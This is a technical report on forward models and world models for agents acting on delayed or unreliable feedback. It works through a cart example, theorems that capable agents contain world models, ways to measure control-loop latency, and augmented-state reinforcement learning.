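# Forward models and internal simulation in agents that act on late or unreliable feedback

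## The basic ideas behind forward models and delayed feedback

A forward model takes the state of a system and an action, and predicts the next state or observation. Engineers build forward models into controllers, many neuroscientists think that animal brains contain something similar, and AI researchers train neural networks to act as forward models for robots and software agents. An agent can use a forward model to estimate the current state from old information, or to predict the result of an action before taking it. A forward model might also make an agent easier to inspect, because people can record the model's predictions and compare them with what happened, but this isn't guaranteed.

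### A cart with an old picture

A cart rolls along a straight track at 2 m/s. A camera measures its position, and a computer (the agent) sends it a new command 20 times a second, so one control step lasts 50 ms. Each camera reading takes 250 ms to reach the computer. The cart travels 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m in that time, so each reading arrives showing the cart half a metre behind its current position. The delay, written d, is 5 control steps. Average human reaction time is also about 250 ms in some populations, according to research cited in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023).

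At constant speed, the computer can correct for the delay by adding half a metre to the measured position. That correction is too large when the cart brakes. Suppose the computer has commanded a deceleration of 4 m/s² for the last five steps, and the camera took the latest reading before the braking took effect. Since that reading, the cart has covered 0.375 m instead of 0.5 m and has slowed to 1 m/s. The right correction depends on the commands sent since the reading, so the agent needs a record of its recent commands and a model of their effects.

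A controller that ignores the delay can make the cart swing to and fro, which is worse than stopping it in the wrong place. Suppose the controller pushes the cart towards a mark and reverses the push once the cart has passed it. Because the feedback is late, the controller keeps pushing the wrong way for a quarter of a second each time the cart crosses the mark. Tanaka, Ishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, give the engineers' rule of thumb that oscillation and instability can be expected once the delay is about as long as the controlled system's time constant, which is roughly the time it takes to respond. A delay of a quarter of a second may therefore be ruinous for a small drone but harmless for a barge, which responds much more slowly.

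### The decision problem

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The state $s_t$ is a full description of the system at step t, which for the cart is its position and velocity. The action $a_t$ is the acceleration that the computer commands. The observation $o_t$ is the information that reaches the agent, here a position reading. The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores the step, for instance minus the distance from the mark. A policy is the rule or network that chooses an action based on what the agent knows.

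*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the Markov decision process (MDP), which combines these pieces. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Position and velocity together meet this condition, but position alone does not, since a cart at the 3 m point could be rolling either way. The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

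In an MDP the agent sees the state itself, whereas in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it receives observations drawn from a distribution $p(o_t \mid s_t)$. The cart's problem is partially observed even without any delay, because the camera shows where the cart is but not how fast it is going. The agent therefore has to work from its history, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, where $g$ is the task. A belief is a probability distribution $p(s_t \mid h_t)$ over the states the system may be in now, given that history.

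Liotet points out that the agent in an ordinary POMDP usually never learns what the past states were. Under a pure observation delay, it does learn them completely, but late. Partial observability and delay can also occur together. *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (2024) defines a delayed POMDP as a POMDP paired with a probability distribution over delays. The cart's lag is fixed, so its distribution assigns probability 1 to d = 5.

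### Forward model, inverse model and policy

The cart's forward model is two lines of school physics. With position x, velocity v and a step of 0.05 s,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.05\,v_t + 0.00125\,a_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.05\,a_t.$$

Applying the equations five times from the state at the last reading, once with each recorded command in order, gives the figure of 0.375 m. A chain of predicted states like this is called a rollout. A real cart is also affected by friction and perhaps a slight slope, so each step would add a small error, and the next step would start from a slightly wrong state.

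An inverse model computes the action that would produce a desired result, the reverse of what a forward model does. To slow from 2 m/s to 1.8 m/s in one 50 ms step, the cart needs an acceleration of −0.2 / 0.05 = −4 m/s². Sometimes no action can produce the desired result, such as a complete stop within 50 ms, and in other systems several actions may produce nearly the same result. A policy, unlike either model, chooses what to do given a goal. It may use a forward model, an inverse model or neither.

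Zhu shows how the three fit together by splitting one joint probability in two ways:

$$p(o_{t+1}, a_t \mid h_t, g) = \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g) = p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, g)\; p(a_t \mid h_t, o_{t+1}, g).$$

The middle expression is a policy times a forward model. The right-hand expression is a forecast made without knowing the action, times an inverse model. The same log of observations and actions can train all four. Unlike the other three, the forecast made without the action can't help the agent choose an action, because it averages over whatever the agent did in the training data. If the cart braked in half of the recorded runs and coasted in the rest, the average forecast falls somewhere between the outcomes of braking and coasting.

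Model-free RL learns a policy directly from experience, or learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation or action. The cart would make many trial runs, and training would strengthen the commands that tended to come before good scores. The result need not include any prediction of where the cart will be next. Such a policy can still learn to brake early if its input includes the recent commands along with the last reading, so late feedback alone does not make a forward model necessary. According to Oh, the drawbacks are that training takes many real trials and the policy is tied to one task. If the reward changes, much of the learning has to start again.

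In model-based RL, the agent learns a forward model, or starts with one, and uses it to make decisions. It may compare candidate commands by rollout before sending one, or it may generate artificial experience and train a policy on that. According to Oh, the main benefit is that the model still works when the goal changes, because how the cart moves does not depend on where someone wants it to stop. Using a model also reduces the number of real trials needed, which matters when a trial can break something. But the agent's choices are only as good as the model. Zhu adds that average accuracy can be misleading, since a small error in situations the policy visits may do more harm than a large one elsewhere.

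### How feedback goes wrong

Delays enter a control loop at three points. Observation delay is a delay in sensing, execution delay is a delay in carrying out a command, and inference latency is the time the agent takes to compute its next action. Inference latency can be long. Liotet recalls that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, spent more than 30 seconds on its first move. This did no harm in a slow game, but it would be unworkable on the cart.

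For planning, observation and execution delays add up. If the cart's brakes take 100 ms to act, the agent has to choose each command for a moment seven steps after its last reading, not five. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two kinds of delay are equivalent for planning in teams of cooperating agents, each with a partial view. Whether a delay of d steps is in observation or execution, an action that takes effect at step t is based on the same information, namely observations up to t − d and the agent's own actions up to t − 1. The best achievable behaviour is therefore the same, provided that both versions choose their first d actions from the same starting information. In their experiments, however, standard algorithms had more trouble learning with execution delay.

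Designers often treat the delay as constant. Liotet lists examples ranging from one step in simulated driving to 63 steps in active flow control, where the agent controls how a fluid moves. But the delay over a wireless link varies from message to message. For a flying robot, it could well grow with distance from the computer, so the robot's own movements would change the delay.

Readings can also fail to arrive. If the cart's computer loses one frame, its newest reading is six steps old and the picture is off by 0.6 m. Sensors that run at different speeds cause a similar problem in normal operation, because at most instants the slower sensor has no new reading. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) includes handling such mixed-rate data among the basic properties that a world model needs.

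When delays vary, readings can also arrive out of order. Suppose the frame that shows the cart at 2.1 m arrives before the previous frame, which shows it at 2.0 m. A program that orders frames by arrival will calculate that the cart is rolling backwards at 2 m/s. Time stamps prevent this error. Liotet calls delays without time stamps "anonymous" and in 2023 knew of no RL work on anonymous delays in observation or execution.

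Readings are also noisy. If each position may be off by 2 cm in either direction, a speed computed from two successive frames may be off by up to 0.8 m/s. Averaging over more frames reduces this error, but the average describes an earlier moment, so reducing the noise can add to the delay.

### Late rewards are a different problem

Much of the RL literature uses "delayed" to describe rewards, where the difficulty is deciding which action earned them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) treats this credit assignment problem as learning an action's influence on an outcome from finite experience. If the cart gets a single score after 200 commands, it has little information about which of them helped. Liotet distinguishes these sparse rewards, like the result of a chess game, from rewards that belong to a specific step but arrive later. The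 second kind usually slows learning without changing how well the final policy performs.

Once training is over and the policy no longer changes, the cart can drive without receiving any reward, so late rewards no longer matter. But it still needs its position at every step, and late position readings keep making it overshoot for as long as it runs. The rest of this report is about late observations.

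If observations arrive late but rewards arrive immediately, the reward contains information about the present state. For example, if the reward is minus the cart's distance from the mark, the agent can work out how far off the cart is now. A task that delays only the observations may therefore be easier than it looks if the agent can use the reward as an input.

### What "world model" means

"World model" is a much looser term than "forward model". Zhu (October 2026) finds its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". Zhu notes that people apply it to predictors of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators and models that produce observations and actions together, and that even a policy arguably contains a world model implicitly. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by output into renderers (pixels), simulators (states) and planners (actions). The Shanghai team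 object that this classifies only outputs, since a single internal model could in principle produce all three.

Confusion about what counts as a world model causes practical problems. The survey *World Models* (2026) criticizes the use of the term for video generators that score well on visual realism but cannot take an action as input. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes vision researchers who judge a world model by how its frames look and RL researchers who judge it by task performance, so both can report strong progress with results that have no bearing on each other.

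Here, a world model is a forward model learned from data. It usually works on a compressed internal state and may also predict rewards. This is close to the older RL usage and to what Zhu calls an action-conditioned dynamics model. Zhu defines a world model more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The narrower definition suits late feedback because the agent has to work out what its own recent commands are doing, and a predictor that doesn't take actions as input can't provide that. By this definition, the cart's two equations are a forward model but not a world model, because they weren't learned from data. A video generator with no action input is neither. Zhu also warns against confusing the compressed internal state with the real one. A network learns to compute the internal state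 from its history, and the parts of that state need not correspond one to one with positions and velocities.

### Where the idea came from

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, as World Labs recounts. Control engineers reached a similar idea with the Smith predictor, a controller for processes with long delays, which Miall and colleagues later used to describe human movement, according to *A computational scheme for internal models not requiring precise system parameters*. Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna combined model learning, planning and acting in a single loop, and Jürgen Schmidhuber paired a neural controller with a learned model of its surroundings. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) revived that pairing in *World Models*, using modern networks and raw game images. Their car-racing agent averaged 906 points, above the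 900 that counts as solving the task. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the toolkit was new, but the architecture was already 28 years old in 2018. The Dreamer family of agents builds on the same design.

Current systems are far larger and don't fit neatly into one category. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, released in 2026, is a single open model built to interpret scenes and generate both future observations and actions. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, from October 2026, produces interactive worlds that stay consistent for up to two minutes. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* describes a research experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them in real time, so that the robot could rehearse its moves first.

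## Deciding whether an agent needs a forward model

Building a forward model takes data and engineering time, and an inaccurate one can make control worse, so the first design decision is whether the agent needs one. The cart with the late camera has simpler options. It could stop after each move and wait for a fresh reading, drive so slowly that an old reading is nearly right, or react to the old reading as if it were new. A few theorems bear on when these options fail, but "containing" a forward model means something weaker in those theorems than it would to an engineer looking for one in the code.

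### What a controller with late observations must remember

Volkinshtein and Meir (2009), in *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model*, started from animal movement. Visual feedback on a primate's reach may arrive 200 to 300 ms late, while a fast reach takes only about 150 ms. They asked what must be inside any controller that performs well under such a delay, whatever its design. Their controller is a black box that receives the current task, the state as it was a time d ago, and the contents of its own memory, $m_t$. It has a forward model, by their definition, if some function F always gives the present state from the last two of these:

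$$x_t = F(m_t,\; x_{t-d}).$$

Their worked example has a single number x as its state and a command u between −1 and 1, with dynamics

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u.$$

A constant command u pulls x towards u. The task is to bring x to a target x* as fast as possible, and a new target may arrive at any moment. A controller with access to the current state would use u = sgn(x* − x), pushing up at full strength when x is below the target and down at full strength when x is above it.

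Now suppose the delay is half a second and the last reading was x = 0. If every command since then was +1, x is now 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39. If every command was −1, x is about −0.39. If the target then changes to 0, the right command is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. A controller with the same memory in both cases will send the same command in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

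The general proof is also by contradiction. Suppose that a controller performs every task perfectly, for every target between −1 and 1, and that no function F exists. Then two trials must have the same memory and late observation but different present states, with $s_1 < s_2$. If both trials get the same new target, halfway between $s_1$ and $s_2$, the controller's inputs are identical, so it sends the same command in both. But the only optimal command is +1 from $s_1$ and −1 from $s_2$. The controller therefore fails in at least one trial, which contradicts the assumption that it performs perfectly, so F must exist.

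Restricting the targets to −1 and 1 changes the result, even though the system and the delay stay the same. The rule u = x* is then optimal from every starting point, and it uses neither memory nor observations. (The state x approaches the target without ever reaching it, but no other command closes the gap faster.)

The theorem covers a much wider class of systems. Two states are inseparable if, for every task, the agent can start correctly from both with the same command. If a system has no inseparable pairs, and the controller performs every possible sequence of tasks correctly, then F exists. The proof also requires that the agent can achieve every task from every state and that no permitted command takes the system outside the states under study.

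Inseparable pairs can turn up in realistic problems. Volkinshtein and Meir also analysed a standard model of reaching, in which the hand must arrive at rest after a set time with as little jerk (rate of change of acceleration) as possible. Suppose one hand is at rest and another is 30 cm further along but moving back at 0.5 m/s, both with zero acceleration. If every reach must last exactly one second, their formula gives the same initial jerk for both hands, wherever the target is. If the reach must last half a second, the initial jerks differ. So the theorem applies when the duration can vary from task to task, but not when it is fixed. They point out that an agent may still need a forward model in the fixed case, since their condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

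### A list of past commands is enough

The paper's title implies more than its definition requires. The definition is met if F exists as a mathematical function, even if nothing in the controller computes it.

The augmented state consists of the last observed state and the commands issued since then. In a deterministic system, it determines the present state, so a controller that stores those commands satisfies the definition. Volkinshtein and Meir use this to prove that a suitable controller exists. Their controller simulates the system by storing its commands and solving the system's equations forward from the late reading. But a model-free policy that takes the augmented state as input would also meet the definition, even if it never computed the present position.

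The theorem still shows that, if the tasks are varied enough, a controller that discards its recent commands cannot be perfect, however good its policy is. It leaves open whether to run the stored commands through a predictor or feed them straight to the policy.

The theorem also covers only deterministic systems and exact performance. With noise, no function can return the exact state. Volkinshtein and Meir suggest that the memory should then determine the agent's belief about the state, but they leave the proof for later work. They expect approximate performance to require some kind of approximate model.

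In the example, if the memory and the late reading stay fixed while the target moves gradually from −1 to 1, the optimal command flips from −1 to +1 as the target passes the present state. An outsider could therefore find the present value of x by watching how the command changes with the target, without opening the controller. A more recent theorem extends this method from the present state to the dynamics.

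### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that chooses actions to achieve a given goal. Their setting has no delay, the agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another on the next step, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

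The competence requirement is a regret bound. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is the failure rate. An outsider can provably extract an approximate model of the environment from the policy of any agent that meets this bound.

Suppose a robot hand has a 0.7 probability of grasping a cup on each attempt, and an examiner doesn't know this probability. The examiner gives the robot a goal with two branches. The robot meets the goal if it does action A first and then at most k of its next ten attempts succeed, or if it does action B first and then more than k of them succeed. A and B can be any two different actions, since they only show which branch the robot has picked.

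| k | Chance that at most k succeed | Chance that more than k succeed | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The examiner raises k until the robot switches from B to A. An ideal robot switches at k = 7, and the estimate is (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. More attempts would give a finer estimate. The examiner needs only the robot's first action for each value of k, so the robot never has to carry out the attempts. The examiner can build a complete transition model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

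A less competent robot blurs the switching point. With δ = 0.5 it may pick the worse branch whenever that branch has at least half the chance of the better one, which is true here at k = 6 and k = 7. The switch can then come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, if p is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

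For p = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. An agent with a failure rate of 90% needs depth 901 to reach 0.075. So even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it has some success on very long goals. Rare events are an exception, because at any finite depth an agent with a nonzero failure rate can meet the bound without learning certain improbable transitions. This could matter a good deal in practice, since rare outcomes are often the dangerous ones.

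The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy puts no limit on the transition probabilities. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

A simplified version of the procedure was tested on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. Extraction worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the regret bound, which suggests that the method is robust. However, the agents were model-based to begin with, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but is no evidence that agents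 trained without a model develop one.

### Randomness and hidden states

Policies in practice are often random, and agents rarely see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed the assumptions that the policy is deterministic and that the agent sees everything. For random policies, the proof needs a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two branches would always get at least half of the best achievable success, yet its choices would carry no information about the environment. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For deterministic policies, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals suffice, each offering a choice between only two sequences.

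The result extends to hidden states even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes acknowledges is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the true states, whether or not the agent can see them. After the first action, moving at random is an optimal way to pursue these goals, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. It needs knowledge only to choose the more likely branch at the start. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for being slow. This second caveat seems serious for late feedback, since a delay does most of its harm when time is short.

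*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead uses tests that refer to observations. Each test fixes a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on whether the resulting observations will fall in a given set. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret on these bets, even one with a random policy, must distinguish in memory between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. But without further assumptions, an outsider cannot recover the hidden dynamics from an agent's good performance under partial observability. The apparent conflict with Cifuentes arises because the goals in the two results refer to different things.

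Nayebi's version is probably more useful for delayed control. Suppose two histories of the cart end with the same late reading, but the cart has braked since the reading in one and accelerated in the other. The readings due over the next few steps will differ, so an agent that bets well on them has to remember which commands it sent. The lesson about stored commands therefore also applies to systems with noise. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

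Goyal and Yadav reach a similar conclusion for agents that are optimal on a rich enough class of goals (*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*). Their examiner can reset the environment to put the agent through the same history repeatedly. The model they extract predicts observations, not hidden states.

Real agents may not always meet such competence requirements. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic policy is suboptimal and looks only at the current state, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds at every goal depth. This makes a blanket claim that an agent "has a world model" hard to justify, but it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues, whose bound applies up to a chosen depth and whose proof uses only a small set of goals. Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at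 a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. They show that behaviour does not determine the true dynamics outside the certified transitions. Their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it suits an examiner who already knows the environment and wants to check the agent against it.

### Holding a model and using one

One objection to all of these results is that an agent may not use the model that an outsider can extract from it. Suppose a robot's policy is a table listing the best first action for every goal. The examiner could run the grasping questions on it and recover a success rate of about 0.65. That rate is implicit in the pattern of the table's entries, but nothing in the robot represents it as a number or predicts what a grasp will do.

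Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They aimed to show that the agent must have learned the true dynamics, which makes those dynamics a limit on how capable it can become. They also offer a variant in which the procedure recovers the agent's own model, but it assumes that the agent has such a model and acts nearly optimally according to it, which is the point in dispute. The conference proceedings list the paper as Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), *General agents need world models*, though the proof supports "contain" better than "need".

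If the robot's fingertips get wet and its success rate at grasping falls to 0.4, an agent that calculates its choices from a stored rate only has to update that number, while an agent that looks up its choices in a table needs new entries for every goal that involves grasping. Before a risky action, an agent also can't consult a model that is only implicit in its choices, unless someone first extracts the model and builds a planner around it. The evidence that some networks plan internally comes from studies of their activity, not from these theorems.

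### Predictors that emerged without training to predict

In an older experiment, a predictor developed because it was useful to the agent. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019), the policy received the true observation with probability p at each step. Otherwise it received the output of a second network, which took the previous observation (real or generated) and the action as input. The policy had no signal indicating which it had received. Training adjusted both networks to increase reward, which did not depend directly on prediction accuracy.

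One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and keep it there. Agents solved it while seeing 10% of the frames, and still solved it half the time while seeing 5%. In a car-racing game, they could drive the track while seeing 30%. To check whether the second network had learned anything about the world, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and then moved them to the real pole task. Some of these policies could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. But when the original agents had seen most frames, the second network learned no useful dynamics, because those agents could manage without it.

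The predictors were also only partly accurate. One predicted that the pole would balance at a slant. In a grid world, a typical one predicted well only for moves down and to the right, which was enough to collect apples and avoid fires. Some grid-world networks produced outputs that made no sense as predictions, and policies using them did almost as well. Evidently, a network used in place of a forward model can help an agent even if it doesn't predict what will happen.

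The experiment is limited evidence about whether an agent needs a forward model. The designers supplied a component with exactly the inputs and outputs of a forward model, so only its contents emerged. Observations were missing at random rather than late. The emergent models outperformed a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict, but not one ten times wider. The experiment is best read as an early demonstration that optimizing for a task can produce a partial forward model, covering roughly what the task demands.

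### When something simpler is enough

A designer can start by working out every state the system might be in now, given the last reading and any commands the agent could have sent since. If one command is right for all of those states, on every task the agent will face, a memoryless policy is enough. If the cart can accelerate or brake at up to 4 m/s², its commands over a 250 ms delay can shift its position by 12.5 cm either way and its speed by 1 m/s. When the mark is 20 m ahead and the cart is at rest or rolling slowly, it should accelerate in every case. Close to the mark, no single command is right for all the possible states, because the cart needs 12.5 cm to stop from 1 m/s but more than a metre from 3 m/s.

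The next option is to slow down. The position error is roughly the speed times the delay, so a cart that must stay within 5 cm of where it thinks it is can travel at most 0.2 m/s. At that speed, 20 m would take 100 seconds instead of 10. If accuracy matters only in the last metre, the cart can slow down just there, which adds less than five seconds to the trip.

Waiting works if the system stays put while the agent waits, and if the delay has a known upper limit or the readings carry time stamps. Without a known limit or time stamps, the agent can't tell when it is seeing the result of its last move. The cart can stop and wait a quarter of a second for a current picture, but a pole balanced on it would fall over if the delay were long enough. Balancing may not require a precise model of the dynamics when feedback is prompt. Freeman and colleagues note that a controller designed for a badly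 wrong model of the pole will often stabilise the real one. This doesn't necessarily hold when feedback is late.

If none of these is acceptable, the agent should store the commands it has issued since the last reading and give them to the policy as input. That may be enough for a single fixed task. A separate forward model becomes worth adding when the goals keep changing, or when the agent has to compare actions before committing to one. Irreversible actions require prediction even when feedback is prompt, because the agent has to decide whether to take them before it can see their results.

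## Measuring the delay and recording what the agent has done

An agent that stores its recent commands has to store enough of them to cover the total delay from sensing to actuation. This delay is hard to guess, so the designer should measure it on the real system.

### Timing the loop

The usual way to measure the delay is with timestamps. The sensor attaches the time of capture to each reading, and the receiver compares it with its own clock when the reading arrives. The two clocks must be synchronised, which Nilsson and Bernhardsson (1997), in *LQG Control Over a Markov Communication Network*, considered easy to arrange.

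Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, describe a way to measure the total delay without synchronized clocks. The agent stamps each command with the time on its own clock when it began computing the command. The robot attaches to each reading the stamp of the command in force when it took the reading. When the reading arrives, the agent subtracts the stamp from the current time on the same clock. If commands take 100 ms to reach the cart by radio and readings take 250 ms to return, the first reading with a given stamp arrives about 350 ms, or 7 control steps, after the agent began computing that command. If the agent's and robot's clocks are synchronized, the agent can also use the time the reading was taken to divide the 350 ms into observation delay and execution delay.

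Timestamps capture only the delays that the software can record. If the brakes take another 50 ms to engage, the designer has to measure that separately, for instance by commanding a sudden stop and checking when the cart starts to slow. An image taken with a long exposure has no exact capture time, and neither does an observation assembled from several sensors. In both cases, Ramstedt and colleagues advise keeping a record of commands long enough to reach back to the oldest part of the observation.

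### From milliseconds to control steps

The delay in control steps is

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{latency}}{\text{control period}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, applies this formula to a robot that takes 50 commands a second, so the control period is 20 ms. The policy is π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The latencies come from Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*

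| Where the policy runs | Latency | d |
|---|---|---|
| Datacentre GPU, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| Datacentre GPU over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Datacentre GPU over a wired link and a fast cloud | 23.4 ms | 1 |
| Datacentre GPU over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Consumer GPU, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| The robot's own computer | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Datacentre GPU over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Datacentre GPU over 4G and a slow cloud | 273.4 ms | 13 |

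Jiang and colleagues calculated these best-case latencies by assuming that the hardware always runs at its peak rate. For one setup on the consumer GPU they calculated 30.4 ms, but a carefully optimised program took 36.8 ms. If the robot's own computer were slower than calculated by the same proportion, its latency would rise from 52.6 ms to about 64 ms and d would be 3. The figures also leave out the time the robot takes to carry out a command.

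Ordinary software can be much slower. Agouzoul timed SmolVLA, a model less than a quarter the size of π0, at an average of 405 ms on an older consumer GPU, which gives d = 20. A designer who took d from the table because the model was small would badly underestimate the delay.

Rounding down can also understate the delay. If a robot accepts new commands only at the start of each 20 ms control step, a result that is ready after 52.6 ms waits until 60 ms, which is three steps. Ramstedt and colleagues round up, which seems safer when deciding how many commands to store.

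An agent can't infer the delay from the rate at which results arrive. With a 4G connection and a slow cloud, a robot that waits for each result before requesting the next gets fewer than 4 results a second. Jiang and colleagues calculate that overlapping the requests would raise this to about 50, but each result would still be based on an observation 273.4 ms old.

### When the delay varies

If the cart's delay averages 250 ms but ranges from 150 to 350 ms, correcting for the average can leave the position estimate off by up to 20 cm in either direction at 2 m/s. If each reading has a timestamp, the agent can correct for the actual delay. The agent also needs a record of its actions that covers the longest delay it is meant to handle, so the designer should note the upper percentiles and the maximum delay as well as the mean.

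Agouzoul's timings of SmolVLA barely varied, with 95% of runs finishing within 407.5 ms. But those runs all used the same observation on one GPU, and Agouzoul notes that delays in real use vary with GPU scheduling, network traffic and the input. Ramstedt and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi delays between a computer and a flying robot, with outliers of up to a second, or 50 steps of 20 ms.

One remedy is to hold every message until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay constant. Nilsson and Bernhardsson object that this makes the delay longer than necessary and can degrade control. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) revives the idea for RL, converting a random delay with a known maximum into a constant one so that methods built for constant delays apply. With the Wi-Fi outliers, a strict version would hold every message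 for a full second. Ramstedt and colleagues instead discarded any message that a newer one had overtaken. Delays above 80 ms then almost never mattered, and capping them had no visible effect on performance.

Variation in the delay does less harm when it is predictable. In one of Nilsson and Bernhardsson's examples, commands arrived either immediately or most of a control period late. Control was good when late arrivals were rare, and also when prompt and late arrivals strictly alternated, because the controller could plan for the next delay.

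### The augmented state

When the agent sends a command, the next reading to arrive shows the effect of a command it sent d steps earlier. Late readings therefore don't have the Markov property, because the next one depends on that earlier command, which isn't contained in the last reading or the new command. A learning algorithm that treats late readings as states will credit the new command with a change that the earlier one caused.

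Delay severely impairs learning. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm. Its average score was 3,228 without delay and 398 when it saw only readings five steps old.

The augmented state repairs this by adding the missing commands:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\; a_{t-d+1},\; \ldots,\; a_{t-1}).$$

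The next reading, $s_{t-d+1}$, depends only on the first two entries of the augmented state. When it arrives, the agent replaces the old reading with it, drops $a_{t-d}$ and adds $a_t$ at the end. The new augmented state depends only on the previous one and the latest command. This is the Markov property, so the agent can use any standard RL algorithm on the augmented state.

*Closed-loop control with delayed information* (Altman and Nain, 1992) established this for data networks. In its example, a controller sees the length of a queue one time slot late and chooses between two arrival rates. The best policy switches rates at a threshold length, which depends on the controller's last choice because that choice affects how many items have joined since the reading. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) covered constant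 and random delays in observations, actions and costs. It showed that the equivalent problem without delay differs from the original only in the number of states.

Because constant observation and execution delays are equivalent for planning, the required length of the record depends only on their total. With an observation delay of two steps and an execution delay of three, the agent needs its last five commands. The two oldest have acted on the robot since the reading, and the other three have not yet taken effect.

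Varying delays weaken the equivalence between action delay and observation delay. If a newer command arrives before an older one, the robot may never carry out the older one, but a sensor reading that arrives after a newer one doesn't change how the robot moves. Ramstedt and colleagues therefore give the agent the two delays as separate inputs.

### The cost of a long record

With 4 possible actions and d = 10, each observed state can come with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different action histories, and a table of values would need an entry for each. Neural networks avoid the table, but a body with 17 continuous controls and d = 20 still adds 17 × 20 = 340 inputs. A network can easily accept these inputs, but it needs a lot of experience to learn what they imply.

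Many of these histories are redundant. If the four actions are moves up, down, left and right on an open grid, the 1,048,576 histories lead to only 121 different squares. An agent that knows which square it is on does not need to remember the route.

### Learning on augmented states

SAC and similar algorithms train two networks, an actor (the policy) and a critic (a value function). Several methods from before 2025 reduce the burden that the augmented state places on one or both networks.

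DCAC, which Ramstedt and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes better use of stored experience than SAC does. The commands in that experience come from older versions of the policy. With a total delay of five steps, the commands sent after the start of a stored fragment cannot have affected the next five readings, so DCAC replaces them with ones that the current policy would choose and keeps the readings and rewards unchanged. The critic can then learn from several steps of reward at once, as if the current policy had produced them. DCAC learned much better than SAC with the same augmented input, but both networks still have to process the full record.

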